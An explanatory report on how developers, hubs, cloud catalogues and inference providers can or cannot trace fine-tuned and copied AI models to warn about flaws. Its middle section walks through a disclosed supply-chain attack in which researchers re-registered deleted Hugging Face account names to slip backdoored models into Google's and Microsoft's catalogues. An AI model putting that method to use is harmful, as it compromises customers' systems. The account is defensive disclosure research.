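Once OpenAI shuts down its own GPT-4o fine-tunes on 14 January, the only ones left in ordinary service should be Microsoft's, which will run until 31 March under the February schedule. Unless Microsoft shares its records, OpenAI's records will cover none of the GPT-4o fine-tunes still running, even though OpenAI trained the model and never released the weights. OpenAI could still ask Microsoft to forward a warning or switch the models off, but Microsoft would have to find them.

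## Open-weight models that organisations modify and run privately

A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own servers does for itself the fine-tuning that OpenAI and Microsoft do for their customers. It can keep records as good as OpenAI's, but there may be no record outside the company. The work usually begins with a download from a hub, though, which leaves some traces.

### From the download to the internal server

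Suppose an insurer wants a model that sorts claims. An employee downloads an open-weight model from Hugging Face and copies it to the insurer's storage. Engineers fine-tune it on old claims and load the result onto a server that only staff can reach. AMD's *Tutorial 01*, written for customers of its AI software, describes a similar process. The tutorial's server loads the weights from a storage folder and makes the model available under a name the operator enters, `tiny-llama-argilla-v1`. That name suggests the base model, but the operator could have entered one that doesn't, such as `claims-v1`.

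| Where a trace may remain | What it contains | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Public download count | Number of requests for certain files | Anyone |
| Request log | Time, country and a coded user or network address | Hugging Face, and publishers who buy an export |
| Access form, if the base model has one | Name, email address and date for each person | Hugging Face and the model's publisher |
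| Private hub repository | The fine-tune, and its parent if somebody entered it | Hugging Face and authorised staff |
| Training settings | Where the starting weights came from | The company |
| Company model registry | Whatever the company enters | The company |

The developer of the base model can read at most the first three, all of which concern the download. Half of Hugging Face's holdings are private, and if the insurer stores its fine-tune there privately, the developer still cannot see it.

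The training settings may not name the base model either. Software from Anyscale, which sells tools for running AI workloads, lets engineers specify the starting weights with either a Hugging Face identifier, which names the base model, or a path to a folder in their own storage. If they use a path, someone has to remember which model was in the folder.

A model registry is a company's internal catalogue of its models and their versions. It is potentially the most useful record, because it can connect a running model to its training job and base model. But as on a public hub, this works only if somebody entered the base model. Outsiders also have no access to the registry.

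An insurer that had lost its records of which models it had downloaded would get little help from its Hugging Face account. According to Hugging Face's *Download Analytics*, administrators can see how much data each employee downloaded and the date of the last download, but not which models. Hugging Face keeps the usage data for 90 days. Its *Audit Logs* page lists events such as creating, moving and deleting a repository, but not downloading from one.

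### What a developer can learn from downloads

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub measures a model's downloads by counting every request for a file that most users will need, usually a settings file called `config.json`. This includes requests for information about the file that don't fetch the file itself. For models in the GGUF format, every file counts, so someone who copies a repository with ten quantised versions adds ten downloads.

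A model's download count can therefore greatly overstate or understate its use. Hugging Face offers companies with Dell servers ready-made software packages that download a model's weights when they start. A company that restarted ten of these every day, without keeping a local copy, would add 3,650 downloads a year. Another company could download the model once and copy it to 500 machines, which would add one. Many companies can do this with the internal store from which their employees fetch outside software. JFrog's *How to download private/gated models from Artifactory using HuggingFace Repositories* explains how to set up such a store for models.

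The totals can also change later. In the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, users reported that the all-time counts of several models had fallen, which should be impossible for a simple running total.

In the Hugging Face forum thread *Analytics for model downloads*, James, the publisher of a model with a million downloads, asked who was using it. James wrote that people kept asking this and there was no way to answer. The reply was that Hugging Face did not log which user downloaded which model, for privacy reasons.

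Publishers can now pay for more detail. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes an add-on to the company's top business plan that exports one line for every request. Each line gives the time, the country, the software that made the request, and a hash of the user's ID, or of the network address if the user was not logged in. A hash is a code calculated from the original that cannot be turned back into it. The publisher can therefore see that several requests came from the same account, but not whose account it was. Hugging Face creates the hashes, so if it has kept the records, it could presumably match them to its users and send those users a warning on the developer's behalf. For an anonymous download, it would have only a network address.

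A publisher can "gate" a model with an access form, which requires users to share their contact details before downloading it. Hugging Face's *Organizations* recommends this to organisations that need to track access for licensing or privacy reasons. According to Hugging Face, the publisher can then download a list of each person's username, full name, email address and date of request. Of the traces in the table, only this list would let a developer write directly to people who had downloaded a flawed model.

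The list still has gaps. Publishers have to turn the form on, and people who download a republished copy, such as one of Unsloth's, fill in only the republisher's form, if there is one. Approval goes to an individual rather than an employer, so a large company may appear only as someone's personal email address. One approved employee can supply everyone else at the company through an internal store. Some hosting companies do something similar. Exoscale, for example, uses a customer's credentials to import a gated model once, then runs it from its own stored copy.

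The list also does not show what people did with the model. Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* describes a system in which one request can give someone access to a group of models, including those the publisher adds later. Somebody on the list may therefore never have downloaded the flawed model, and many of those who did may only have tried it out.

### Fine-tuning services that hand over the weights

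Companies without suitable hardware can pay a service to fine-tune an open-weight model for them. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a guide for the university's researchers, describes one such service, Together AI. Its customers can download their fine-tuned models and run them anywhere, which OpenAI's customers cannot do.

Tinker, a fine-tuning service from the AI company Thinking Machines, opened to all customers on 12 December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Customers write the training program, and Tinker runs it on its own machines. During training, customers can save checkpoints, copies of the model at a given moment. Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* explains how to export a checkpoint for use elsewhere. Tinker keeps the original until the customer deletes it or it expires.

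Until the export, Thinking Machines is in much the same position as OpenAI. Afterwards, it can still send a warning, but it cannot test, change or switch off the customer's copy, or know whether the customer has trained it further, passed it on or deleted it. If the customer uploads the copy to Hugging Face with Tinker's own command, the new repository is private by default, according to Thinking Machines' *tinker checkpoint*.

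Saved copies make fine-tunes harder to count at Thinking Machines, as they do at OpenAI. A sample listing in the same instructions comes from an account with 1,792 checkpoints. It shows three of them, and two are copies of one model's final state, one saved for further training and the other for use. Most of the rest may be intermediate copies that nobody will run. Thinking Machines could list every checkpoint without knowing how many were in use.

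Customers may also remove the most obvious sign of a fine-tune's origin when they export it. Tinker trains adapters with a common method called LoRA, and whoever runs an adapter has to know its base model. Thinking Machines' *Merge into a HuggingFace Model* shows how to combine the two permanently:

W_merged = W_base + (B × A) × (alpha ÷ rank)

Here W_base is one table of weights from the base model, and B and A are two much smaller tables that training produced. The rank is the width of B and the height of A, and alpha controls how strongly the adapter acts. If W_base has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the rank is 16, B and A together contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W_base. Multiplying B by A gives a table the same size as W_base, which can be added to the original weights.

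Merging a LoRA adapter into its base model produces an ordinary model that runs without the adapter or a separate copy of the base. Its weights are still close to the base model's, so a provenance test might reveal the connection, but only to someone who has the file. According to Together AI's *Deploy a fine-tuned model*, customers who download a LoRA fine-tune get merged weights by default.

### Servers left open to the internet

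Outsiders normally cannot reach a company's internal model server, but some operators leave theirs open by accident or for convenience. Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it is installed on unless the operator changes one setting.

SentinelLABS and Censys found 175,108 open Ollama servers in a 293-day scan that recorded 7.23 million observations. A little over 30 per cent of the servers were in China, according to The Hacker News. Of all the servers, 36 per cent appeared only once. About 23,000, or 13 per cent, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for 76 per cent of all observations. These servers are the most likely to be in regular use.

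By one classification, 56 per cent of hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet connections. By another, 32 per cent were on telecom and residential networks and 32 per cent were on the networks of the largest cloud companies. Labels were missing for 16 to 19 per cent of hosts, but complete labels would not have identified the operators, since a rented cloud server can belong to a student or a bank.

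The three leading model families, Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, ranked in the same order whether the researchers counted observations, hosts or days. Llama and Qwen2 appeared together on 40,694 hosts. Of all hosts, 48 per cent had at least one model in the Q4_K_M compression format, which stores weights at roughly four bits each. A similar share offered models that could call other software, so a flawed model on one of those hosts might affect that software as well as produce bad text.

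SentinelLABS warns that so much uniformity could let a single flaw affect a large part of the network at once. This worry is reasonable if the flaw is in a popular base model or in the software that reads the compressed files. The shared format matters less if the flaw is in one model's weights, because a compressed Llama and a compressed Gemma2 have different weights.

The scan is also a weaker guide to the number of derivatives than its size suggests. Every Q4_K_M file is a quantised copy and therefore a derivative, but thousands of hosts may hold the same ready-made file from a public site. A private fine-tune on one of the scanned hosts could also go unnoticed, because operators can rename a model and a family label such as "llama" can cover the original, a fine-tune of it or another developer's model with the same design. In an example from Modular, which makes software for running models,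 the command that starts the server gives the public name of a base model but loads the weights from a private fine-tune, so somebody who saw only the name would think the model was unmodified.

Asking the model itself is not much better. *Ollama Drama* (2025), by the scanning firm Censys, reports sending two questions about purpose and instructions to about 10,600 open Ollama servers. Roughly 1,500 answered at least one. One replied that it was ChatGPT, based on GPT-4, which was almost certainly wrong because OpenAI had not released GPT-4's weights.

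The same Censys study concluded that many of the hosts it counted in one Amazon network were honeypots, decoys that security teams set up to attract attackers. A snapshot from a single day in September 2025 recorded open Ollama software on 21,100 hosts, more than half of them in that network. Over 70 per cent of the hosts in the network appeared to be running 49 or more services at once, while none at the German hosting company Hetzner ran more than 26. Leaving out hosts with more than 45 services cut the total to about 10,600.

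SentinelLABS does not describe a similar filter, so its 175,108 hosts may include many decoys. But halving the number would not be a sound correction, because decoys may stay online longer or shorter than real servers, and the two studies covered different lengths of time.

But the scan has a larger bias toward undercounting. It covers only Ollama, and only copies that accept requests from strangers. A hospital or bank with a competent IT department would keep its server behind a firewall, where this kind of scan could not find it. There is no reason to think that open servers are a fixed share of all private ones, so their number cannot be scaled up to estimate the total.

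### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

Organisations sometimes announce their private models. Many Chinese hospitals did so after DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025, and researchers have counted the announcements.

For *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (2025), Jiang, Wang and colleagues searched the websites and official WeChat accounts of the 100 top-ranked hospitals in China on 20 May and 28 June 2025. They excluded hospitals that only planned to use DeepSeek. They found 58 deployments in 48 hospitals. The first dated from 10 February, and within a month there were 37, in 33 hospitals.

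At least 37 of the 58 were private deployments, one of which also used a cloud service. The hospitals did not disclose the arrangement for the other 21. Because the count includes only what hospitals announced, 48 is a minimum for these 100 hospitals. It cannot be extrapolated to the rest of the country, where hospitals have less money and publish less.

An investigator could easily identify these operators, which are well-known institutions with public addresses, but often not the models they run, the reverse of the difficulty with Ollama. In 32 of the 58 announcements, hospitals did not specify which version of DeepSeek they were running, and they rarely said whether anyone had modified it. Five hospitals mentioned choosing training data as a way of managing risk, and one of the 48 mentioned fine-tuning. Others may have fine-tuned the model without saying so, or may have run it unmodified.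 An unmodified copy is not a derivative, but its operator would need the same warning about a flaw.

*Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected WeChat announcements from 20 January to 20 March 2025, covering 20 leading hospitals and ten early adopters outside that group. Eight of the ten early adopters were running the version with 32 billion weights, the one with 70 billion, or both, instead of the full R1, which has 671 billion.

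DeepSeek made its official versions of those sizes by distillation, training other companies' models on R1's answers. The 32-billion version is a derivative of Qwen and the 70-billion one is a derivative of Llama. If the hospitals used the official versions, a flaw in that Qwen model could affect five of the ten and a flaw in the Llama model could affect four, with one hospital in both groups. A hospital's IT staff might ignore a warning about Qwen because they believed they were running DeepSeek.

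Lv and colleagues report that every hospital preferred to run the model locally. Their table supports this for all ten early adopters and for 14 of the 20 leading hospitals, but lists the arrangement at the other six as unknown. One author works for Digital Health China Technologies, a supplier whose hospital models are described in the paper, so the paper's general enthusiasm should be treated with some caution. The table is still useful because it names each hospital.

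Broader totals are harder to check. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025) reported that nearly 90 large hospitals were using the model. The Star's *DeepSeek's AI in hospitals is 'too fast, too soon'* (2025) reported at least 300 hospitals by early March 2025, and The Wire China cited a count of more than 755 hospitals and clinics as of May. The totals cover different kinds of institution, and none separates use on private servers from use through DeepSeek's or a cloud company's API.

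*Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 571 medical professionals at 102 institutions, and 43.3 per cent reported that their institution had deployed DeepSeek. The respondents were volunteers recruited through professional networks, and several could come from the same hospital, so this figure is not the share of institutions that had deployed it. Four in five respondents had never used DeepSeek to help write clinical records, one of the main purposes that hospitals had announced.

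Researchers who build a hospital's system sometimes publish a much better record of it. Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*, surveyed users of a system on the University Medicine Magdeburg's own servers in Germany. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a system at a Japanese university hospital and identifies its main model as Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It also identifies a small second model, EAGLE-3, which drafts text for Kimi to check. The hospital's staff, or an outsider who had read the paper, could match a warning about either model to the system in minutes. An insurer with a similar system would have little reason to publish a paper about it.

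## Copies in cloud model catalogues and custom-model imports

Many companies that adapt open-weight models run them in Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud instead of on their own servers, so the cloud company also has a record of the model. How useful that record is for tracing a flaw depends mainly on whether the customer adapted the model inside the cloud service or adapted it elsewhere and then imported it.

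### How a hub model gets into a catalogue

A cloud catalogue is a list of models that customers can deploy on the cloud company's machines without obtaining the files themselves. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has one in Bedrock and also runs SageMaker, a broader service for training and running models. Microsoft's catalogue is part of Foundry, and Google's is called Model Garden.

Microsoft gives the most detailed description of its procedure in a July 2026 article on Hugging Face. Microsoft and Hugging Face pick models popular on the hub and check their licences. They repair or exclude any that would need outside code to load. Microsoft then downloads the weights once, checks them against the model card and stores them in Azure, its cloud. It tests each model on different hardware, then publishes the model in the catalogue with a version number.

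The customer chooses a model and a template, which fixes the hardware and software settings, and Foundry runs the model in the customer's own subscription. According to Microsoft's *Announcing Foundry Managed Compute* (2026), the template also covers quantisation. A customer could therefore be running a quantised derivative while believing the model is unmodified. The deployment also does not add to the hub's download count.

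Developers of gated models get slightly more information. According to Microsoft, Foundry asks for the user's Hugging Face access token and checks that the developer has approved that user. The developer's list of approved users should therefore include somebody at each company that deploys the model through Foundry.

Google adds popular Hugging Face models to Model Garden automatically and generates the deployment settings for each one, according to Google Cloud.

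### Live links and stored copies

A catalogue entry may be a live link, which contains only the model's name on the hub, so the cloud service downloads the files from there when a customer deploys the model. Or the entry may lead to a copy that the cloud company downloaded in advance, like Microsoft's.

If a developer uploads corrected weights under the same name, new deployments that use a live link get the correction, unless the link specifies an older revision. Deployments already running keep the weights they loaded, at least until a restart makes them download the files again. With a stored copy, even new deployments get the flawed weights until the cloud company downloads and publishes the corrected ones.

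If the developer deletes the model instead, new deployments that rely on a live link fail, which at least alerts the customer, while a stored copy keeps working. Microsoft's article on Hugging Face mentions weekly additions to the catalogue but no check for models that their developers have since corrected or withdrawn.

Foundry's version numbers should help an investigator establish which weights a customer has. Customers can pin a version or go back to an earlier one, which the article presents as an advantage, but this also lets them stay on a flawed version. Microsoft automatically updates the software around a model, even in running deployments, but does not change the weights of a generally available model.

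### Model names that changed hands

A live link can also lead to someone else's model. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' security research group Unit 42, demonstrated this at both Google and Microsoft in *Model Namespace Reuse*. A model's name on Hugging Face starts with its owner's account name, which anyone can register again if the owner deletes the account.

The researchers checked the Hugging Face models offered in Vertex AI, the Google platform that then contained Model Garden. They found several whose owners had deleted their accounts, though Google still listed the models as verified. They registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded their own model under the old model name, with hidden code that opened a connection to their servers. When they deployed the catalogue entry, Vertex AI fetched the new model, and they gained access to the isolated environment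 where it ran. The same method worked in Microsoft's catalogue, where they obtained the permissions of the customer's endpoint. They removed the hidden code after each demonstration.

A customer may have no warning of such a switch. When an owner transfers a model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so software that uses it keeps working. If the owner then deletes the old account, a stranger can register its name and upload a model under the old model name, and the same requests will return the stranger's model. Saraf and Balassiano also found reusable names on Google's data-science site Kaggle and in thousands of software projects on GitHub.

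The researchers reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now checks daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment. The researchers also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but describe no specific fix by either and wrote that the risk remained. Microsoft (2025) had announced plans in May 2025 to host certain models' weights on Azure. Stored copies should close this route for the models they cover, provided Microsoft downloaded the right files.

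The research also shows that a hub name is not enough to identify a base model when tracing a flaw. Two customers could deploy the same catalogue entry a month apart and receive unrelated weights. The researchers recommend specifying an exact revision or keeping a copy in trusted storage. Either would prevent the weights from being switched, but would also stop corrections from arriving automatically.

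### Two kinds of record in Bedrock

Suppose the insurer with the claims model moves to Bedrock. It can have Bedrock fine-tune a base model offered there on old claims, or its engineers can fine-tune a model elsewhere and import the result. AWS's *Submit a model import job* explains how to convert the files to Hugging Face's format, upload them to Amazon's S3 storage and start the import. The engineers have to enter names for the model and the job, the location of the files and the permissions Bedrock should use, but they do not have to identify the parent model.

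AWS documents the resulting records in AWS's *GetCustomModel*, for models tuned in Bedrock, and AWS's *GetImportedModel*.

| Information | Tuned in Bedrock | Imported |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | `baseModelArn` | No field |
| Type of change, such as fine-tuning or distillation | `customizationType` | No field |
| Architecture | No field | `modelArchitecture` |
| Training data | Location of the files | No field |
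| Training settings | `hyperParameters` | No field |
| Source of the model files | No field | `modelDataSource` |
| Job that created the record | Tuning job, if there was one | Import job |
| Search filters for the base | Immediate base or foundation model | None |

An ARN is AWS's unique identifier for anything in its cloud. The base model's ARN includes the exact version, such as `meta.llama3-1-8b-instruct-v1:0` for one of Meta's Llama models. AWS's *CustomModelSummary* lists the base model's ARN as a required field in the short record that a search returns.

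With AWS's *ListCustomModels*, the insurer can list all its tuned models built on a given base. One filter matches the immediate base, which may be one of the insurer's own earlier fine-tunes. Another matches the foundation model, AWS's term for a model in its catalogue. The second filter should also find fine-tunes of earlier fine-tunes, although AWS does not explain how it treats them. If it does find them, the insurer could retrieve every generation in one search, whereas someone tracing a model family on Hugging Face has to repeat the search for each generation.

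Bedrock detects an imported model's architecture, or general design, from its files. AWS gives `mistral` as an example. A model with that architecture could be from the French company Mistral, a fine-tune of a Mistral model, or an unrelated model. AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model* says that Bedrock also accepts models customers have trained from scratch. The architecture can therefore rule out a parent but cannot confirm one. If the flaw is in a Qwen3 model, the insurer can probably ignore an import recorded as `mistral`, but an import with the Qwen3 architecture needs further investigation.

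For example, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import* recommends two sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, the Llama-based versions of R1. The architecture of an imported copy would correctly identify it as part of the Llama family, but would not show its connection to DeepSeek. If DeepSeek's training had introduced a flaw, only the model's name or file names might reveal that connection, and the customer chooses both.

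Searching is also harder, because AWS's *ListImportedModels* filters only by name and creation date. The results can include the architecture, which would let a customer sort them by hand, but the field is optional and AWS's sample result omits it. A customer could tag a model with its parent's name when importing it, but AWS would struggle to search these tags across accounts because each customer decides whether to add one and how to word it.

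The format for `baseModelArn` allows the base to be a custom model that the customer imported. The record would then lead back to the import, but it might not be possible to trace the model any further.

### Who can answer which question

AWS's instructions cover what customers can look up in their own accounts, including models that other accounts have shared with them. They do not describe what AWS staff can search, so the third column is an inference from the fields that AWS stores.

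| Question about a flawed base | Customer | AWS | Developer of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models tuned in Bedrock came from it? | Can filter its own account | Should be able to search the same field across accounts | Cannot see the records |
| Which imported models came from it? | Needs a tag, a telling name or its own notes | Can narrow the list by architecture, then would have to compare weights | Cannot see the records |
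| Is the flaw still present? | Can test its own models | Could run tests if its contracts allow | Needs the customer's help |
| Who should receive a warning? | Knows its own staff and users | Knows the account holder | Has to ask AWS |

The invented example in an earlier section assumed that each cloud provider knew the base of every model its customers stored with it. That assumption is realistic for models tuned in Bedrock but not for models imported into it. If half of the 220 derivatives on Cloud A's record were imports without a named parent, its coverage would fall from 22 to 11 per cent.

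In 2025 Google introduced a feature that, like Bedrock's, accepts outside weights. Huang (2025) describes it as a way to deploy a customised open model with a couple of commands. In July 2026 Microsoft still listed a similar feature as a planned addition to Managed Compute, the part of Foundry that runs open-weight models.

AWS's retirement schedule could increase the share of imports. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists 26 open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen, that Bedrock will stop running on 30 March 2027. Customers have not been able to start new fine-tuning jobs on them since 30 September 2026. A customer who wants to keep building on Llama 3.1 can still download the weights, fine-tune them elsewhere and import the result. Unlike the record for the old fine-tune, the record for the imported model would not name its base.

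### Notices about retirements and flaws

AWS announces model retirements by email, on its Health Dashboard and through alerts in Bedrock, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's copy of the AWS blog post *Understanding Amazon Bedrock model lifecycle*. AWS gives six months' notice for most models launched since 7 September 2026 and 45 days' notice for the rest.

Microsoft gives at least 60 days' notice for generally available models and 30 for previews. It sends emails and posts advisories in Azure Service Health, where customers can set up text-message alerts. It now plans to run fine-tunes of GPT-4o until 1 October 2027, about six months longer than it announced in February.

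Google publishes dates in its release notes and seems to email customers as well. A customer quoted one of these emails in a forum thread, *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*.

None of these policies describes a regular notice for a flaw in a model's weights. Microsoft comes closest by reserving the right to an "emergency retirement" at short notice if a model has compliance or security problems. The policy does not specify whether this would cover customers' fine-tunes. AWS applies OpenAI's retirement terms, including their exceptions for safety and compliance, to one closed model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

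Google uses Hugging Face's scanner to check hub models' files for malware every day and removes any flagged model from the gallery. It also marks suspicious models but still lets customers deploy them. A malware scan looks for harmful code in the files, so it would not normally detect a model that had learned to write insecure software. Google's guide does not mention warning customers who deployed a model before the scanner flagged it.

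Customers with questions may not know whom to ask. Microsoft refers users of its Hugging Face collection to Hugging Face's forum or support staff, although neither company trained most of the models.

### Confidentiality and searches by base model

AWS could search its own records for models tuned from a flawed base and write to the account holders itself, so the base model's developer would not learn who they were. The search would use one field that AWS already holds and would not open the training data or the weights. Customers keep models in private accounts partly to hide them from competitors, but that is a weak objection to this kind of search.

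Giving the developer the customers' names would be a bigger intrusion, because the names would reveal which companies were building on which model, and the developer might compete with some of them. If the list leaked, attackers would also know where to look for the flaw. A total would disclose much less, though a total of one or two could still identify a customer in a small market.

A thorough search of imported models would require comparing customers' private weights with those of the flawed base. Customers can encrypt an imported model with their own key, and many would reasonably object to the comparison even if their contracts allowed it. AWS could instead add a parent-model field to the import form. Customers could leave it blank or get it wrong, as uploaders do on Hugging Face, but AWS could warn those who filled it in correctly without inspecting their files.

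AWS could also warn every customer who has imported a model with the same architecture as the flawed one. Many of those customers' models would be unrelated to the flawed model, and some customers would no longer know where their weights came from. But the others could check their own records, and AWS would not have to open any files.

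## Endpoints run by third-party inference providers

A company can pay an inference provider to run an open-weight model instead of downloading the model or renting a cloud server. The provider runs the model on its own machines, charges for each request, and supplies an endpoint, a network address that accepts requests and returns the model's output but not its weights. Outsiders can often buy access to the same endpoint and query the model directly, which they cannot do with a model behind a company's firewall.

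### What a caller sees

A caller sends text and the name of a model, and receives the model's output, usually with the name repeated and a count of the tokens used. Some providers add token probabilities, which show how likely each possible next token was, but many return only text, according to *One Token Is Enough* (2026). The caller cannot see the weights, any instructions the provider adds or the route a request takes, as Chen notes in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026).

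The provider can run different versions of a model under one name. If it compresses Llama to save memory, it has made a quantised derivative, but customers still request it as Llama. It can also redirect traffic to another version without changing the name. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes both practices. The French government had this problem on compar:IA, its public website for comparing models' answers in French. Its operators tried to avoid heavily compressed models, but according to *compar:IA* (2026) they could not always see or control what their suppliers were running.

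Endpoints offering the same model can give noticeably different results. *Token Arena* (2026) tested 19 endpoints for gpt-oss-120B, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, and found that scores on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by 9.5 points. Compression could explain some of that variation, but so could harmless differences in settings. *DiFR* (2025) compared public Llama 3.1 8B endpoints with a copy run on the researchers' own machines. A mismatch there could likewise mean heavy compression, or only a different template for formatting the user's message.

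This matters more to someone choosing a supplier than to someone tracing a flaw. All 19 endpoints are labelled with their base model, so an investigator can treat them all as potentially affected and test each with a few prompts that would reveal the flaw.

A developer of open-weight models also has to test other companies' endpoints from the outside. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI announced a free tool for checking whether providers run its Kimi models correctly. According to an earlier notice on Kimi's developer site, Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across providers, and users had no easy way to check.

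### Who knows what is running

| Endpoint | What the name refers to | Who can send requests | Who knows what is running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model under its public name | A base model, or a compressed copy of it | Any customer | The provider |
| Customer's private fine-tune | A label that the customer chose | The customer and anyone it authorises | The provider and the customer |
| Resold access to another company's model | Whatever the reseller advertises | Anyone who pays the reseller | The reseller, or only its supplier |

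Providers advertise their open models, so an investigator can find those endpoints by searching for the base model's name. A private fine-tune doesn't have to appear in any public price list, even when many people use it, as with the model Fireworks AI runs for the coding tool Cursor.

When a provider runs a private fine-tune as an adapter, it knows the base model. If the customer uploaded merged weights instead, the provider may know only the architecture, as with models imported into Bedrock.

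### An audit of resellers

Some resellers offer closed models in countries where the developer does not sell them, often at a discount. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services shadow APIs. Its definition covers only services that sell access on their own credentials and do not document where they send requests, so it excludes OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure. The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. Individuals who did not clearly disclose their identity ran 15 of them, and four had shut down by the time the paper was finished.

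Zhang and colleagues then tested three popular services directly. They bought access to the same eight OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models from each, 24 endpoints in all. To identify what was running, they used LLMmap, a program that sends a fixed set of questions, converts the answers into numbers and finds the closest entry in a database of known models. An endpoint failed if the closest entry was not the advertised model, and 11 of the 24 (45.83 per cent) did. Another three matched the right model, but their distance from its entry was more than 1.25 times that of the official API.

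In four of the eleven failures, the closest match came from a different developer. One service's GPT-4o mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, one service's DeepSeek-Chat resembled Google's Gemma 2, and two services' GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In the other seven, the closest match was another model from the same developer, though not always a weaker one, since an endpoint sold as GPT-5 mini resembled the full GPT-5.

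If the Qwen match is right, a warning about Qwen2.5-7B would apply to an endpoint that customers know as GPT-4o mini, and searching for Qwen would not turn up that endpoint.

Some of the matches are doubtful. The official GPT-5 was at a distance of 13.1 from its own database entry, while the two suspicious endpoints were 20.9 and 23.5 from the entry for GLM-4-9B. The closest entry can be a poor match if the real model is missing from the database. The two endpoints also scored only about 2 and 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics test, which would be surprising for a model with nine billion parameters.

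Estimates of LLMmap's error rate also differ widely. Zhang and colleagues tested it on six endpoints whose real models they knew. It wrongly flagged genuine endpoints in 3 per cent of trials and missed substitutions in 5 per cent. But *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLMmap flagged 5 of 16 genuine endpoints, and raised 19 false alarms in 30 trials with varied instructions and settings. *KBF* promotes a rival method, and LLMmap had to be adapted for the comparison, which may have hurt its performance. At a rate of 5 in 16, LLMmap would on average flag seven or eight of 24 endpoints even if all were genuine. Eleven failures would still point to some substitution, but to much less than the headline figure implies.

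Zhang and colleagues also tested statistically whether the official and resold models' answers could have come from the same source. The test also indicated that the GPT-4o mini endpoint resembling Qwen differed from OpenAI's. However, it flagged honest endpoints in 29 of the 30 trials that Fang and colleagues ran with varied settings.

An endpoint can be identified as the right model and still behave differently from the official API. All three services' Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints passed the LLMmap test, yet they answered only about 37 per cent of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 per cent for Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have reduced or switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning to save money.

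The researchers took their measurements between September and December 2025 and do not extend the results to the 14 services they did not test. They acknowledge that a service's answers alone cannot prove which model is running, or show whether a substitute is a fine-tune, a compressed copy or a different version.

Other audits have found fewer mismatches. Fang and colleagues used questions about obscure numerical facts that the official model answers consistently, though sometimes incorrectly. They flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms but did not establish the cause. Six of the seven were sold as Claude models. Their method flagged none of the 16 endpoints that served the advertised model. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models from one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a color" and found that 92 of 96 endpoints matched the advertised model. The audits tested different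 endpoints by different methods, so the falling rates do not show that resellers have become more honest.

### Matching a safety evaluation to the model now served

A company that serves its own model can also change what the model's name refers to. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents and APIs of nine such companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, to see whether an outsider can connect a published safety evaluation to the version customers now receive.

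| What the company provides | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or versioned model names | 9 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 |
| Documentation of a name that stays fixed to one version | 5 |
| A list showing which version each general name now refers to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1, in part |
| A way to confirm that an API reply came from the evaluated version | 0 |

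Anthropic names a fixed version, but some of its results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores across several internal versions. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while API customers can request `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The report does not specify which dated version produced the results.

DeepSeek changed the model behind the name `deepseek-chat` across ten documented releases in nineteen months. If researchers found a flaw in one of those releases, a customer who had used that name throughout would need to know the date of each use to tell whether the flaw applied to it.

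Abraham and Bucknall also reviewed seven companies that host other developers' models. Only Together AI disclosed how it compresses each model. It lists gpt-oss-120B in MXFP4, a format that uses about four bits per weight. Groq, another host, does not state its precision for the same model. Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents, so a tester can use the hash to request the identical version later. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run that version, and they cannot tell from the hash which model the deployment is based on.

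One person did the scoring, although a co-author later checked the evidence. The zero in the last row means that the researchers found no public way to make the check. It is not evidence that any of the nine companies swapped a model after evaluating it. Outsiders looking for such changes may also face contractual limits, because the terms of service of six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking or competing uses.

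### Testing for a suspected parent

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that an investigator with access to an endpoint can use to check whether the model behind it is a fine-tune of a flawed base model. The test needs only the models' outputs. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only partly, so a fine-tune tends to continue a sentence the same way its parent does.

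The investigator sends T unfinished sentences to both models and compares the first token of each reply:

μ = (number of prompts on which both models give the same next token) ÷ T

The sentences need several plausible continuations. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost any model would continue with "be".

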